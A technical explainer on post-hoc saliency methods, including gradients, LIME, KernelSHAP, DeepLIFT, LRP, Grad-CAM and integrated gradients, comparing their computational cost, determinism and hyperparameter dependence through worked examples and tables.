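# Computational cost, determinism and hyperparameter dependence of post-hoc saliency methods

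## What saliency methods compute and the three properties compared

A saliency map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it mattered to one output of a trained machine-learning model. The features might be pixels, groups of pixels, word pieces, time steps or columns of a table. Many researchers call the map an "attribution". People use these maps to check, for example, which parts of an X-ray a classifier uses or whether a lending model uses an applicant's age.

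Dozens of methods compute such maps. They differ in how much computation one map takes, whether a second run gives the same map, and how much the map depends on settings the user has to choose. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, call these properties computational efficiency, determinism and hyperparameter dependence.

Suppose a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a chihuahua, 224 pixels on each side. A pixel-level map gives a number to each of the 50,176 pixels, and plotting software usually shows the numbers as a heat map over the photograph. High values around the ears and muzzle would mean that the network's score for "chihuahua" depended mostly on those pixels. Other maps are coarser. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) splits photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection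 of labelled images, into 50 superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that each count as one feature. A map of such a photograph therefore holds 50 numbers.

In a study of tabular data, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each record has 12 columns, so its saliency map is 12 numbers. With KernelSHAP, one of the study's two methods, these numbers are in units of probability and add up to the difference between the forest's prediction for that person and its average prediction over 40 other records. A score of +0.08 for age would mean that age accounts for eight percentage points of that difference.

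These methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model without changing its parameters. Patel checked this by comparing a digital fingerprint of every split, threshold and leaf value in the forest before and after computing the explanations. A short rule list or a linear equation needs no post-hoc method, since a person can read the reasons off the model itself. A saliency map describes only the model. If age scores highly, the forest used age, but the score doesn't show whether age affects income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count reading such scores as causal among the common failures in applied work.

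### Three families of methods

Gradient-based methods start from the derivative of the model's output $f(x)$ with respect to each feature of the input $x$. The simplest map, called vanilla gradients, scores feature $i$ by $|\partial f(x)/\partial x_i|$, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. Other methods average gradients over many altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the copies. Integrated gradients uses copies on a straight line between the input and a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. These methods all need a model with usable derivatives, such as a neural network. Patel's forest doesn't qualify, because its output jumps from one value to another as a feature crosses a threshold.

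Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and scores it by how far the output drops. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates hundreds or thousands of random variants of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The equation's coefficients are the scores. These methods don't need access to the model's internals, so some users have to choose them. For example, a computational biologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed works with proprietary models through web pages that accept data and return predictions but don't provide gradients.

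Shapley-style methods borrow a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The features are the players, and a coalition $S$ is a subset of features that stay present while the rest count as absent. If $v(S)$ is the model's output for a coalition and $d$ is the number of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

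The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in output when that feature is added, over every order in which the features can be added. The number of coalitions, or subsets of features, doubles with each extra feature. Twelve columns give 4,096 coalitions, and 50 superpixels give about $10^{15}$. KernelSHAP therefore evaluates a random sample of coalitions and fits a weighted regression to the outputs. It replaces the absent features with values from background data, a sample of real inputs.

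The families overlap. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley-style values using gradients. It draws a baseline from the data, picks a random point between that baseline and the input, takes the gradient there, multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline, and averages over many such draws. KernelSHAP runs the model on altered inputs, as perturbation methods do, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a special case of LIME with a particular weighting and no penalty term. Computing time depends more on how a method calculates its values than on what it estimates. On the same image and network, Boggust and colleagues measured times on the order of a tenth of a second for GradientSHAP and ten seconds for KernelSHAP.

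### Counting the cost of one map

A forward pass is one computation of the model's output for one input. A backward pass follows a forward pass and runs back through the network to compute the gradient of that output. Black-box methods use forward passes only, and their natural unit is the model evaluation, one forward pass on one input row. The time for one map is then roughly

$$T \approx N \times t + T_0$$

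where $N$ is the number of passes, $t$ is the time per pass and $T_0$ is overhead, such as cutting an image into superpixels or solving a regression.

$N$ grows quickly. Patel's KernelSHAP runs combined each of 1,500 coalitions with 40 background records, so one map took 60,000 model evaluations, compared with 5,000 for LIME on the same row. Each KernelSHAP map took about 2.5 seconds, or some 40 microseconds per evaluation. At that rate, explaining all 16,281 test rows in nine versions of the experiment with three repeats would have taken nearly 13 days of computing. Patel explained 120 rows instead, and chose the forest's settings for prediction speed because model calls take up most of KernelSHAP's running time.

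The same calculation holds for much slower models. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to bank forecasts, where each evaluation is a full run of the forecasting model. Evaluating $M$ distinct coalitions therefore takes about as long as $M$ runs, or less if the bank reuses stored results or runs several forecasts at once.

With a small model the overhead shows. Chugh and colleagues timed LIME on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal histories, with 50, 100, 200 and 500 samples, and measured 0.028, 0.038, 0.056 and 0.113 seconds. A straight line with 0.019 seconds of overhead and 0.00019 seconds per sample fits all four almost exactly. At 50 samples, then, two thirds of the time is overhead, and at 500 about a sixth. (The time per sample includes generating the sample, so it is somewhat more than pure model time.)

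$T_0$ is not always a constant, though. BayesLIME, a variant of LIME that calculates which samples would be most informative before it queries the model, took 14.6 seconds in the same test, about 130 times as long as LIME. Both methods made 500 queries, so they would be rated equal by number of passes, but nearly all of BayesLIME's time must have been spent on something other than the predictions.

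### Where the three properties come from

Boggust and colleagues observed that people pick saliency methods because they are popular or easy to run. They reviewed 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations of methods, drew candidate attributes from what these had in common, and tried the attributes out on a broad set of methods. After repeating these steps, they settled on ten attributes. Five describe how a method operates, including the three properties compared here. The other five cover how a map responds to changes in the input, the label or the model, and how people perceive it. They then held nine interviews of 30 to 60 minutes to test whether the attributes helped people choose a method.

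Computational efficiency is how much computation it takes to produce the map. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), gradient-based methods took 21 to 40 milliseconds per image and occlusion took 11 seconds. Hyperparameter dependence is how sensitive the method is to parameters that the user specifies. Even a method with few parameters can be highly sensitive, because one bad choice can spoil the map, as when integrated gradients uses a black baseline on X-rays, where black carries meaning.

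A method is deterministic if it always gives the same map for the same input, label and model. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed, so fixing the seed reproduces the map. Patel fixed a seed for every explanation. This makes the method repeatable but not deterministic, because another equally good seed gives a different map. TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for tree models, needs no seed. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten TreeSHAP runs on one input had zero variance, while KernelSHAP's variance was 0.007.

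The interviewees disagreed about whether they wanted determinism. A radiologist worried about maps that highlight slightly different parts of an image on each run, because a small area can decide a diagnosis. A single map might skew the reading, and comparing several would take too long. A developer of saliency methods welcomed the variation, because a model may have several sets of features that would each justify its answer. This developer looks for models that rely on irrelevant cues and wanted to see all of those sets.

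Boggust and colleagues also had the interviewees sort the attributes by importance. For the three properties the counts were:

| Property | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Hyperparameter dependence | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Computational efficiency | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The radiologist did not rate efficiency, so that row has only eight ratings. Nine people, four of them from the researchers' professional network, are too few for statistical analysis, but their reasons are informative. One of the two who called efficiency essential computes maps for entire datasets. The biologist, who has plenty of computing power, called it unimportant. The developer who hoped to use variation still rated determinism as nice to have.

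### The exact value and the estimate

Whether variation between runs is useful depends on its source. Every method has a target quantity, the exact value it would return with unlimited computation, but a single run may only estimate it. Sarpong and Commey credit an older framework, Quantitative Input Influence, with separating the question about influence from the procedure that estimates the answer. Two KernelSHAP runs that differ only in their seed estimate the same target, so the difference between their results is sampling error and is weak evidence, if any, of a second reason for the prediction. A developer looking for a second reason would probably do better with SIS (sufficient input subsets), which searches for minimal groups of pixels that are each enough for a confident prediction. It deterministically returns a set of these groups for each input.

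A deterministic method can still be inaccurate. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ with input 1 and baseline 0. The exact integrated-gradients score is the difference in output between the two, 0.993. A one-step approximation uses only the gradient at the input, where the curve is nearly flat, and gives 0.034 on every run.

The user's settings divide in the same way. A defining setting changes the target quantity, and a precision setting changes only how closely a run approaches it. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), another of Sarpong and Commey's examples. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. The baseline is a defining setting because both answers are exact and more computation would not bring them closer together. The number of steps along the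 line from the baseline to the input is a precision setting.

A setting is a defining setting if it would still matter with unlimited computation, and a precision setting if it would not. The amount of noise in SmoothGrad is a defining setting, as are the division into superpixels and the weighting by distance in LIME. The number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad and the number of samples in LIME are precision settings. Some defining settings are easy to overlook. For example, LIME's software sorts every numerical column into quartiles by default, and Patel, who was studying the effects of that kind of binning, had to switch it off.

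A fixed background set of 40 records is part of the definition of the target. If the software draws 40 new records for each run, the target changes between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats this redrawing as one of the sources of randomness that make repeated runs produce a distribution of explanations.

### More samples, more time, less variation

The number of samples is a setting that affects both computation and repeatability. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found on census, bank and credit data that the variance of KernelSHAP's estimates is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples. Using four times as many samples therefore about halves the typical spread between runs but takes about four times the computation.

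Patel measured that spread by rerunning each method and changing only the seed. The resulting difference is the noise floor. For KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions, the median difference in the score for age was 0.0003. If Covert and Lee's pattern holds, using 375 coalitions would cut the time from 2.5 seconds to about 0.6 and double the difference to roughly 0.0007. The 12 columns allow only 4,096 coalitions. Evaluating all of them would take less than three times as long as Patel's runs and leave no sampling error for that background set.

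That option is not available with fifty superpixels, so a user who explains photographs by sampling has to decide how much variation to accept. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) reports that repeated explanations were on average 68% similar for LIME and 60% similar for SHAP, and warns that using fewer samples would save time but lower these figures.

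## Methods that need a single backward pass

Some methods draw no samples, so the user doesn't have to choose how many to draw. They run the network forward once on the input and then pass one signal back from the output to the features. Plain gradients, Input × Gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all work this way. They differ mainly in how each layer changes the signal on its way back.

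These methods take little compute because a single backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every number in the input. A colour photograph with 224 pixels on each side consists of 150,528 numbers. Estimating the gradient by slightly changing one number at a time would take 150,529 forward passes, one for each number and one for the original photograph.

### The cost of a backward pass

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplication by matrices of weights. Suppose a layer computes $z = Wx$, where $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The forward pass through this layer takes $mn$ multiplications. On the way back the layer receives $g = \partial f/\partial z$, and the software can compute two things from it. Both formulas appear in *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on training large language models:

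$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = W^\top g, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial W} = g\,x^\top$$

The first product uses the transpose of the same matrix, so it also takes $mn$ multiplications. The second multiplies every entry of $g$ by every entry of $x$, which takes another $mn$.

At each layer, a backward pass can compute two products, one that carries the signal to the layer below and one used to update the weights. A saliency map needs only the first, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and the whole map takes about as much as two forward passes. Training needs both products, so its backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) gives the same factor of two for convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image.

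At each layer, the backward pass computes gradients for the layer's input and its weights, and neither calculation depends on the other. *ZeroPP* (2024) uses this to postpone the weight gradients during training, and a user who only wants a saliency map can skip them. Code adapted from a training script may compute them anyway, in which case a map takes as much computation as three forward passes instead of two.

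Memory is often the tighter limit. Between the linear layers, networks apply functions such as the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns 0 for the rest. To pass a gradient back through such a function, the software needs the function's input. The backward pass can't start until the forward pass has finished, as *Pipelined Training with Stale Weights of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) points out, so the software has to keep values from every layer until then. A black-box method can discard each layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them.

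Take a network of 50 layers that each produce a million numbers, at four bytes per number. Keeping all of them takes 200 megabytes per image, while keeping two layers at a time takes 8. Leaving aside the weights, a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold 80 images at once for gradient maps and 2,000 for forward passes alone. (A ReLU only needs one bit, for whether its input was positive, but standard software usually keeps the full number.)

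### Gradients, Input × Gradient and guided backpropagation

To get the plain gradient map, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, the software puts a 1 at the chosen output and a 0 at every other output and multiplies back through the layers. Input × Gradient keeps the sign and multiplies by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input requires one more multiplication per feature than the plain gradient, and no extra passes. For a linear model, the score is the weight times the feature's value, which is exactly what that feature adds to the output. For other models, the scores need not add up to any particular quantity.

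Guided backpropagation changes the rule at each ReLU. If $z$ is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and $R$ is the signal arriving from above, the signal passed down is

$$R' = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The ordinary gradient has only the first condition. The second one throws away negative signals, which gives cleaner-looking pictures at the same cost of one forward and one backward pass. It also means that the map can miss features that count against the output, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observed.

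A more serious problem is that guided backpropagation's maps may barely depend on the class being explained or on the model's weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the method gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which the maps looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Needing only one backward pass doesn't make up for this. According to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for Captum, a software library for saliency methods, guided backpropagation makes sense only if the model contains ReLUs. Without them, the result is the plain gradient.

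### Grad-CAM stops at a late layer

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) scores regions of an image instead of pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. Let $A^k$ be channel $k$ of a late layer, $y$ the score for the chosen class, and $Z$ the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted channels:

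$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class, and the software then enlarges $L$ to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM needs a full forward pass, but its backward pass only has to go back as far as the chosen layer. In VGG-16, one of the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used, a forward pass takes about 15.5 billion multiplications. The layers after the last convolution account for about 124 million of these, or less than 1%. When the last convolution is the chosen layer, a map therefore takes little more computation than one forward pass, compared with two for plain gradients. Grad-CAM also saves memory, since the software can discard the values from all the layers before the chosen one.

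The short backward pass is unnecessary in some networks. Selvaraju and colleagues show that if a network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer and feeds the averages into a single linear layer, $\alpha_k$ reduces to the linear layer's weight connecting channel $k$ to the class, which can be read directly from the model.

Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 is a 14 by 14 grid, so each of its 196 values covers 256 pixels of the input image. A coarse map can still locate objects more accurately than a finer one. In a test on ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with the object's true position. Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5%, against 61.1% for plain gradients on the same network. Where fine detail matters, they multiply the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, which adds a full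 backward pass and brings back the weaknesses of guided backpropagation.

### DeepLIFT also runs the baseline

DeepLIFT replaces the derivative at each unit of the network with a ratio: how much the unit's output changed relative to its input between the baseline and the actual example. If a unit's input differs from its baseline value by $\Delta z$ and its output by $\Delta a$, the Rescale rule assigns it the multiplier

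$$m = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta z}$$

For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. The method combines multipliers across layers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying along each path from feature to output and summing over all paths. The score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i = m_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$, where $m_i$ is the combined multiplier and $x'$ is the baseline. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

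The software also runs the network on the baseline to get the baseline values, so a single map needs two forward passes and one backward pass, about one and a half times the computation of a gradient map. If a whole dataset shares the same baseline, the software only has to run it once, so 1,000 photographs take 1,001 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes. The main overhead is then the memory needed to store the baseline's values at every layer.

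Using several baselines takes more than one backward pass, because each baseline has its own multipliers and needs its own pass. Shrikumar and colleagues used several baselines for DNA sequences, shuffling the letters of each sequence to make them and averaging the results.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the output value itself, calls it relevance, and shares it out layer by layer. If $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ its weight into unit $k$ of the next layer, the relevance of unit $j$ is

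$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

The sum in the denominator includes the bias, a constant that the layer adds. A unit with a relevance of 8 whose inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes down 6 and 2. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by a value close to zero. Another version, the $\gamma$ rule, favours positive contributions by replacing each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(0, w)$.

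With the $\epsilon$ rule, the forward pass already provides the denominator, so each layer needs one matrix product in the backward pass, the same as for a gradient. The $\gamma$ rule needs a new denominator computed with the altered weights, which adds roughly one more product of the same size. The $\epsilon$ rule may not be worth using, though, because Sarpong and Commey note that it gives the same map as Input × Gradient on ReLU networks without biases.

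In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) compared how much computation different methods need, because their own method requires several maps per image. Input × Gradient and LRP each took one forward and one backward pass. Applying LRP's rules added some overhead, which depended on the implementation but stayed within an order of magnitude of the original computation. The researchers describe this overhead as small, but the bound is loose, since a tenfold overhead would make LRP as computationally demanding as integrated gradients with ten steps.

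The quality of the maps was also tested by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels from each image, starting with those the map scored highest, and tracking the network's output. A lower number means that the output fell faster, so the map was better at finding the patches the network relied on.

| Method | Passes per map | VGG16 (TorchVision) | VGG16 (NetDissect) | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 8.32 | 7.85 | 5.42 |
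| Input × Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 7.08 | 6.24 | 5.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 forward, 10 backward | 6.18 | 6.23 | 4.88 |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward, plus overhead | 5.78 | 4.91 | 3.64 |
| Shapley value sampling | about 4,900 forward | 4.91 | 4.64 | 3.77 |

The 4,900 comes from 25 random orderings of the 196 patches in a 224-pixel image. LRP did better than integrated gradients on all three networks, and on NFNet-F0 it was about level with Shapley sampling. Chormai and colleagues had chosen $\gamma$ for that network using the same test, which probably inflates LRP's result a little, but the comparison still shows that more passes don't guarantee a better map.

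### No sampling, but still some choices

These methods draw no random numbers, so they are deterministic apart from small rounding differences on GPUs. DeepLIFT is an exception when the user generates its baselines at random, for example by shuffling a DNA sequence.

They have no number of samples or steps to raise, so they have no precision settings. One run gives the target quantity itself, and the choices that remain are all defining settings:

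| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Choices besides the target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1 | 1 | Whether to keep the sign |
| Input × Gradient | 1 | 1 | None explicit |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | None |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | Part of 1 | Layer |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | Baseline, rule for non-linear units |
| LRP | 1 | 1, modified | Rule and its parameter for each layer |

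Every method needs a target output, so the user picks a class. Each additional class takes another backward pass but no new forward pass. The user also chooses between the class's raw score and its probability, which the network computes from the raw scores in a final step. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a raw score of $x_1 + x_2$ and a baseline of zero. At $(x_1, x_2) = (50, 0)$, the probability is almost exactly 1, which is 0.5 above its baseline value, and DeepLIFT assigns $x_1$ a contribution of 0.5. At $(100, 100)$, the probability is still almost 1, so the contribution of $x_1$ falls to 0.25 although its value has doubled. With the raw score as the target, its contribution rises from 50 to 100. They recommend the raw score for this reason, and Grad-CAM also uses it.

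Input × Gradient implicitly compares the input with zero, and the choice of preprocessing determines what zero represents. Chormai and colleagues standardised their pixel values, so zero was a uniform grey rather than black.

Applying Grad-CAM at an earlier layer gives a finer grid but requires a longer backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers distinguished much less well between classes. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no late convolutional layer, so *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) instead uses a normalisation layer in the last block and rearranges the patches into a grid.

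*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) names the baseline and the rule for non-linear units as DeepLIFT's only crucial settings. The rule can be Rescale or RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. The choice of software may determine the rule, since Captum supports only Rescale. LRP requires the most choices. For VGG16, Chormai and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in the first two blocks of layers, 0.25 in the third, 0.1 in the fourth and 0 after that. Attention layers need their own rules.

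### What a single gradient misses

On the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$, the gradient at the input missed most of the rise in output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network for which it misses all of it:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and Input × Gradient gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. Guided backpropagation also gives 0, even though $x$ is the only feature and raised the output from 0 to 1. Under the rules above, LRP gives 0 too, because the ReLU's value is 0 and all the relevance goes to the constant 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, however, say that LRP avoids this failure.

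DeepLIFT gives the correct score. With a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input $1 - x$ goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is $-1/{-2} = 1/2$. The linear steps before and after the ReLU each have a multiplier of −1, so the combined multiplier is also 1/2. The feature changed by 2, so its score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

Extra computation doesn't always solve the saturation problem. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs in which either one alone saturates the output, for example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1). Setting one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion uses two more forward passes and still scores both inputs 0. DeepLIFT scores each input 1/2.

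DeepLIFT has a weakness that gradients don't, which is that its scores can depend on how someone wrote the network. These two networks give the same output for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. The gradients are 1 and −1 for both networks. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as free of this problem, but the DeepLIFT scores above use that rule.

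Gradients can also overstate an input's importance. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, Input × Gradient gives 0 at $x = 9.99$ and 10.01 at $x = 10.01$, where the output is only 0.01. In simulated DNA data, Shrikumar and colleagues found that this kind of jump inflated the importance of weak matches to the patterns the network detects.

How much such failures matter depends on the network. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as Input × Gradient, which suggests saturation was rare. In the patch-removal test, integrated gradients was clearly better on one copy of VGG16 (6.18 against 7.08) but no better on another with the same architecture (6.23 against 6.24).

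Removing the biases from a ReLU network avoids the flat stretch in the example and still needs only a single backward pass. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then the same all the way from zero to the input, and the Input × Gradient scores add up exactly to the output. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes image classifiers trained this way. Because the method changes the model, it isn't an option for someone who has to explain a finished one.

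## Methods that average many gradients

Averaging gradients from many points can get past regions where the network's output is flat, without retraining the network. Integrated gradients spaces the points along a line from the baseline to the input, while SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP draw them at random. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, so the user has to decide how many points are enough.

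### Integrated gradients

Suppose the input moves gradually from the baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ along a straight line. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, it has reached $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Over the next tiny stretch $d\alpha$, feature $i$ changes by $(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$, and this changes the output by that amount times the feature's gradient. The score of feature $i$ is the total of these changes over the whole line. If $G_i(\alpha)$ is the feature's gradient at fraction $\alpha$, that total is

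$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Together, the features account for every change in the output along the path from $x'$ to $x$, so their scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

For most networks the integral has no usable formula, so software replaces it with a sum. The original version divides the line into $m$ equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each:

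$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

One map takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. The cost doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* points out.

For the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, a single gradient gave a score of 0. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the exact integrated-gradients score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two come before the bend at $x = 1$, so the sum is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. Fifty steps give 0.96, because 24 points come before the bend and one falls exactly on it, where common software sets the ReLU's gradient to 0.

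Other rules place the points differently. The midpoint rule uses the middle of each step. Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, chosen so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. The table compares the three rules on this function and on the smooth curve $1 - e^{-5x}$ from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Function with a bend, 5 points | Function with a bend, 50 points | Smooth curve, 5 points | Smooth curve, 50 points |
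|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 0.800 | 0.960 | 0.578 | 0.944 |
| Midpoint | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Exact score | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Five Gauss–Legendre points are more accurate than 50 end-of-step points on the smooth curve, but less accurate than either of the simpler rules on the function with a bend. The exact results with 50 points are partly luck, because the bend lies in the middle of the line. If the input is 2.1 instead of 2, the midpoint rule with 50 points gives 1.008.

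A ReLU network has many such bends, so the advantage of Gauss–Legendre is less certain there. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page lists Gauss–Legendre as the default, with 50 steps. The Xplique library's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Two users who both report "50 steps" may therefore have slightly different maps.

### Choosing the number of steps

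The completeness gap is the difference between what the scores add up to and what they should add up to:

$$\delta = \Bigl|\sum_i \hat\phi_i - \bigl(F(x) - F(x')\bigr)\Bigr|$$

To check the error in integrated gradients, one can compare the sum of the attributions with the difference in the network's output between the input and the baseline. This takes at most two extra forward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking every map and adding steps if the error is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference in output, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

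A simple procedure is to start with a small $m$ and double it until the gap is acceptable. On the function with a bend, 10, 20 and 40 end-of-step points give gaps of 20%, 10% and 5%. The points for $2m$ steps include all the points for $m$, so a program that keeps its running sums needs 40 gradients for this search instead of 70. If the output barely differs between input and baseline, a percentage can be misleadingly large, and an absolute limit works better.

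The gap also helps predict how many more steps a map needs. If the gradient changes smoothly, the end-of-step rule's error is at most

$$\frac{L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2m}$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the line. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives this bound for each segment of a path. $L$ is rarely known for a real network, but the $1/m$ is useful by itself, since a gap of 8% at 50 steps should fall to about 4% at 100. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts the method to features that influence one another, measured a gap that roughly halved with each doubling.

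The number of steps needed varies by model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on language models. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen converged more slowly, and the researchers used 1,000 steps for it.

A small gap doesn't guarantee an accurate map, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, if $f$ is the function with a bend and both inputs are 2, the exact scores for $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ are 1 and −1, but five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Both scores are off by 20%, but they sum to 0, the true difference in output, so the gap is zero. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which scores paths inside a network instead of input features, the gap was below 1% at eight steps, the fewest tested.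 The list of top-scoring paths needed more steps to stabilize. At 64 steps, it overlapped by more than 90% with the 512-step list on the vast majority of images.

Some methods have a gap of zero by construction. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's output among its layers, credits each step with the observed change in output, so the credits add up to the total change for any number of steps. The ERIG method of Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divides each observed change among the features using weights that add up to 1, so the attributions have the correct sum even when the weights are poor.

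Comparing whole maps avoids both problems. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* measured how much each map from the image classifier AlexNet differed, score by score, from a 300-step map of the same image, and judged 128 steps sufficient. This comparison takes hundreds of extra gradients per image, so it makes sense to choose $m$ on a small sample and use it for the rest.

### Placing the steps where the gradient changes

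Equal steps waste gradients on parts of the path where the model's output barely changes. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier's probability reached 0.83 a quarter of the way from a black image to the photograph and 0.89 at the end.

The method divides the line into a few intervals and runs forward passes at the boundaries to measure how much the probability changes in each. It then allocates steps in proportion to the square root of the change, because allocating them in proportion to the change itself left almost none for intervals where the probability was nearly flat. On InceptionV3, an image classifier, the method reached a gap of 0.02 in probability 2.6 times as fast as equal steps did, and a gap of 0.005 3.6 times as fast. The extra forward passes took between 0.2% and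 3.2% of the total time. Using more than eight intervals widened the gap, because some intervals again received too few steps.

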